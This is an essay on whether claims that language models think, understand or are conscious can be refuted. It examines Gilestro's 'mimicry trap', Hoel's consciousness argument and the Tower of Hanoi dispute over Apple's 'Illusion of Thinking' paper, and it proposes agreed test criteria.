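A result changes the odds only if it is more likely on one view than on the other. If a sceptic believes that a perfect imitator would do exactly what a thinker does, every success is equally likely on both views, so no success can change the sceptic's odds. Likewise, no failure can change the odds for an enthusiast who believes that a thinker would blunder just as often as a machine that cannot think.

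### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro describes the sceptics' side of this problem. Someone already believes that a certain kind of being cannot have a capacity. When such a being does something that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else, the person reclassifies it as imitation, so nothing the being does can count against the belief.

Gilestro's human example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. In 1772, Boston printers refused to publish her poems because they did not believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent men examined her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". No poem could have changed his mind, because he objected to the poet. Gilestro compares only the form of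 the argument, and stresses that nothing at issue with language models is comparable to the wrongs of slavery.

The animal cases include bumblebees, which learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee do it. When researchers tested them alone, the bees rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the other bee move, so they were not just copying. Gilestro, who studies insects, complains that people dismiss each such finding as reflex. He makes the same complaint about decades of doubt about crows, but it is weaker there because some doubts, such as Heyes's about rooks, came with a rival explanation that further experiments could refute.

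One of the machine cases is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument that language models have no intelligence, however well they perform, because intelligence requires processing meanings and they process only the form of text. Gilestro accepts the logic but asks what observation would show that a model was processing meanings, and finds no answer in Floridi's work. If someone supplied one, Gilestro would withdraw the charge that the claim cannot be refuted.

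Gilestro also accuses Loru and colleagues of a double standard. The researchers had six models judge the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while human non-experts did no better than chance, yet they described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge. The complaint is partly fair, but it is still reasonable to ask how the models reached their judgments, because a model trained on the experts' ratings could simply repeat them.

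To identify the trap, Gilestro proposes seven tests. Failing any one of three is enough:

- No evidence would change the person's mind.
- The quality that the machine supposedly lacks is unobservable.
- The conclusion follows from what the machine is, regardless of what it does.

The other four are only warning signs, which matter when they accumulate: holding humans to a different standard, changing the criteria after a machine has met them, dismissing a performance because of the process behind it, and treating training as disqualifying. Gilestro is right to treat these more leniently. Block's machine, for instance, shows that the process behind a performance can be a good reason to dismiss it.

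The third test seems too strict. Someone who defines cognition biologically to explain bacteria will conclude that Claude lacks cognition because of what Claude is, and they will not have made a mistake. Gilestro partly allows for this by exempting people who treat embodiment as a condition for meaning and don't use it to deny what a model can do.

The most useful part of the proposal is Gilestro's concession test. Sceptics imagine that models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts at everything from mathematics to predicting their own errors, and say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. They must describe a test that someone could run, and do so before the results are known. Passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. Enthusiasts should likewise say which failures would make them concede that a model does not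 think.

### A machine that passes every test

Goldstein and Stanovsky imagine a chatbot, Z, that outperforms people on every language test anyone will ever devise. Anyone can inspect its code, weights and training data, and it apparently has no subjective experience. They ask whether Z understands.

Anyone who says yes is using what Goldstein and Stanovsky call functional understanding, which means doing a task at least as well as a human expert. By this definition, a chess program understands chess and a pocket calculator presumably understands multiplication. Those who say no are using conscious understanding, which also requires subjective experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky don't choose between the two definitions, but they want researchers to notice which one they hold.

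One could object that the answer depends on how Z works, since it might be using shortcuts or a huge lookup table. They reply that shortcuts and tables fail somewhere, and Z never does. This reply is reasonable for any machine that people could build, though Block's machine shows that a large enough table could get through a conversation of limited length.

People who deny that Z understands may be right, because a claim can be true even if nobody can check it, such as the claim that Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday. But they should not cite a real model's errors as evidence that it lacks understanding, because they would also deny understanding to a model that made none. If they think understanding requires consciousness, they need evidence about whether the model is conscious.

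### Hoel's argument about consciousness

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) tries to settle whether these models are conscious by asking what a refutable theory of consciousness could look like. Such a theory uses a system's inner workings to predict what, if anything, the system experiences. Experimenters cannot observe experience directly, so they infer it from what the system says and does, then compare the inference with the prediction.

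Suppose a theory holds that consciousness requires loops of activity in a network. Engineers can replace a network that has loops with one that has none but gives the same answers. The theory predicts that the new network has no experience, but an experimenter who infers experience from the answers will draw the same conclusion as before. Hoel counts this mismatch as a refutation. He calls a theory trivial if it avoids the mismatch by relying only on the answers, because its predictions and the experimenter's inferences then come from the same data and can never disagree.

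The argument applies this dilemma to language models in four steps:

1. A very wide network with a single hidden layer can match a language model's outputs as closely as anyone likes.
2. A lookup table can match that network's outputs.
3. If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table is not, replacing one with the other refutes it, because the outputs stay the same.
4. If a theory implies that the table is conscious too, it must be relying on the outputs, since the table contains nothing else of interest. The theory is therefore trivial.

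Hoel concludes that no refutable, non-trivial theory can count current models as conscious. People may escape the dilemma because they never stop learning, and a fixed table cannot replace a brain that changes with every experience. A deployed model, by contrast, has fixed weights and receives the whole conversation again at each turn. The argument does not rule out consciousness during training, or in future models that keep learning.

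The third step is the easiest to doubt. A table and a model with the same outputs might differ in consciousness. The outputs would then be poor evidence, and the theory could still be true. Hoel replies that people who stop trusting a machine's outputs lose their main reason to think that it is conscious. That is a good answer to someone impressed by what chatbots say, but losing that reason does not show that the machine is not conscious. Hoel also assumes that trivial theories are false, and acknowledges that without this assumption, the result is only that no informative theory counts the models as conscious.

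The argument does not apply directly to cognition. In Hoel's tests, outputs are the only evidence of experience, but many definitions of cognition concern inner workings, which researchers can examine and change. Replacing the Othello network with a table would remove its map of the board, and a probe would show that the map was gone, so the prediction and the evidence would change together. Definitions based on performance are not trivial either. The claim "This model can do whatever a chemist can do" does not concern inner workings, but a few hours of laboratory tests might refute it. Hoel himself accepts that language models have intelligence.

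If the argument is sound, people who think understanding requires consciousness have a reason to deny that current models understand. They also learn from it which change in the models would remove that reason.

### A dispute over disks and boats

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reports the best-known recent experiment against machine reasoning. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. These included Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, and Checker Jumping, in which it swaps two rows of checkers by slides and jumps. In a third, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

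The fourth puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, caused most of the argument. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, one moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

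*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1, which gives *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less before answering as they approached that point, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution method did not help.

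Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One decisive objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, so the experiment had marked models as failing puzzles that nobody could solve. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

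Lawsen also objected that long solutions do not fit in a model's output. A move takes about ten tokens, and some of the models could output at most 64,000. The table tests this objection and another explanation Lawsen mentions, that small errors build up. Its last two columns give the chance that a solver finishes without a mistake if it gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No mistake at 99% per move | No mistake at 99.9% per move |
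|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Below 0.01% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

With 15 disks, the answer is about five times longer than the limit, so failure shows nothing about reasoning. But the answer for eight disks fits easily. Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models choose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some incomplete answers, but not illegal moves. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came after about 40 or 50 moves.

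Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still had trouble at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that token limits were not the main problem in puzzles with up to eight disks.

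The results for River Crossing were different. Gemini had little trouble with solvable puzzles for a two-seat boat, and handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, which takes about 200 crossings. The four-seat puzzle is simpler than its length suggests, because one pair can ferry the others over a pair at a time. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat remained hard. The early failures with three pairs, which had looked like the most damaging result, therefore seem to have been a weakness of particular models.

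Accumulated errors may explain much of the Hanoi result. A solver that gets 99% of moves right will usually solve the puzzle with five disks but rarely with eight, although its ability has not changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating. This would also explain why giving models the solution method did not help, since knowing a method does not prevent slips in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues found that one model collapsed even when it always chose its most probable token, so random token selection is not the cause, though the slips could still arise inside the network.

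### What each side had said would count

Shojaee and colleagues did not say in advance how many disks a thinker should be able to manage, or report how many a person could manage without pencil and paper. Their title calls the models' thinking an illusion, but they conclude that the models lack generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity. The experiment supports only the conclusion.

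Lawsen's better result came from asking several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They mostly wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who asks for an integral by hand does not want to see software do it. The first point is strong, but the second means they are testing whether a model can carry out a method, which is only part of what people mean by thinking. Lawsen writes that the question is not whether the models can reason, and he names no result that would show they cannot.

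Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, did better by stating what they expected. If models reason, performance should decline gradually as puzzles grow, whereas pattern matching should lead to an abrupt collapse, with inconsistent steps and little transfer from one puzzle to another. They tested six models on nine puzzles and again found abrupt collapses, with accuracy often dropping by more than 50%. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but stronger ones have appeared since.

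Their criterion is refutable but badly chosen. As the table shows, a solver with perfectly steady skill also collapses abruptly, because each added disk doubles the work. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula. They also define the threshold of collapse as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, so any decline in accuracy would have one. Their other two signs, inconsistent steps and poor transfer, are more promising.

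Keller and Eisenmann object to inferring from the Apple results that models do not think, partly because cognitive capacities vary even among people. Nobody concludes that a man cannot reason because he gets lost in a long puzzle that his sister can solve. They also argue that, since models now generalise beyond their training data, it is unjustified to count their failures while dismissing their successes as memorisation. This is right, but enthusiasts who count the unit distance proof should also count the failure on eight disks.

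### Sceptics who named a criterion

Some sceptics said in advance what a machine could not do, and two of these predictions have failed. Descartes claimed that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people say. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text could not tell someone how to fend off a bear with sticks.

In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Turing quoted this condition the following year. A machine can now write a sonnet or a concerto in seconds, but Jefferson cared about the feeling and the knowledge behind the work, and he gave no way to check for either.

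According to Gilestro, Floridi denied in 2023 that language models have intelligence partly because they were brittle, failed at simple mathematics and could not pass the Turing test. Models have since passed a controlled version of the Turing test, and in 2026 they went far beyond simple mathematics. Early that year, an agent built on Gemini worked through 700 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection and found apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians checked. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed in May, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The charge of brittleness has held up better, as the puzzles show.

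Gilestro complains that the criteria changed from performance to mechanism when the verdict should have changed instead. The complaint is fair if Floridi's conclusion rested on the performance failures he cited. But citing a failure as evidence does not commit him to conceding once it disappears, and his main argument was always about meaning. At the very least, anyone who still holds his view has lost two of its three supports.

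The proofs refute the claim that language models could never find important new mathematics. Kambhampati never made that claim, and his hypothesis that the models do "approximate retrieval" survives the proofs because he states no limit on what such retrieval can produce. He could make the hypothesis refutable by stating one.

### When it is right to raise the standard

Changing a test after someone passes it is often good practice. If an optician learns that a patient overheard the previous patient reading out the chart, she should use a different one. But if he reads that chart correctly, and then a third, and she still insists that he can't really see, her view never depended on how he did on the charts.

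The optician's first change was justified because she had learned how he could pass without seeing. The researchers who found BERT matching words between sentences were justified in building a harder test for the same reason. Chess also proved easier than people had thought, in that a machine could win by searching enormous numbers of positions, so it was reasonable to stop treating it as a sign of general intelligence.

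A sceptic might now say that mathematical research, like chess, turned out not to need understanding. That would be an evasion unless the sceptic could show how the models find proofs without it. Nobody has shown this for the unit distance proof.

An honest revision of the standard also has to apply to people. If finding a new proof no longer counts as evidence of understanding in a machine, the sceptic should either give it less weight in a mathematician or explain the difference. Enthusiasts may revise their standards under the same conditions. It was fair to stop counting River Crossing with six pairs as a failure, because that version of the puzzle has no solution, but "the model could have done it if it had wanted to" would excuse any failure.

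### What a refutable claim must state

In the procedure by Chen and colleagues, people are already asked to name the system, what it is supposed to understand, and the account of understanding they are using. To make their claim refutable, they must also state, before anyone runs the test, which result would count against it and which excuses its defender may use.

In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, an enthusiast might claim that a model follows a general method, and a sceptic that it retrieves familiar sequences of moves. *LEAD* (2026) describes a useful format, in which the model sees only the current position and gives one move and the resulting position. Errors then cannot accumulate over a long answer, and the tester can tell a badly chosen move from a badly recorded position. Adding the random labels from *A model of errors in transformers* would make familiar sequences less useful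 to the model.

| What to state | The enthusiast's claim | The sceptic's claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | One named model, without tools | The same model |
| Capacity | Follows a general method | Retrieves familiar sequences |
| Test | The next move in 1,000 positions, half with ordinary labels and half with random ones | The same test |
| Result that refutes the claim | Random labels lower accuracy by more than five percentage points | Random labels lower accuracy by five points or less |
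| Excuse to check first | The model may not have understood the new labels, so ask it which of two disks is larger | The model may have practised with random labels, so use a new labelling scheme |

The five points are arbitrary, and the two sides might agree on another figure. They would have to do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, if accuracy fell from 99% to 93%, each side could claim to have won.
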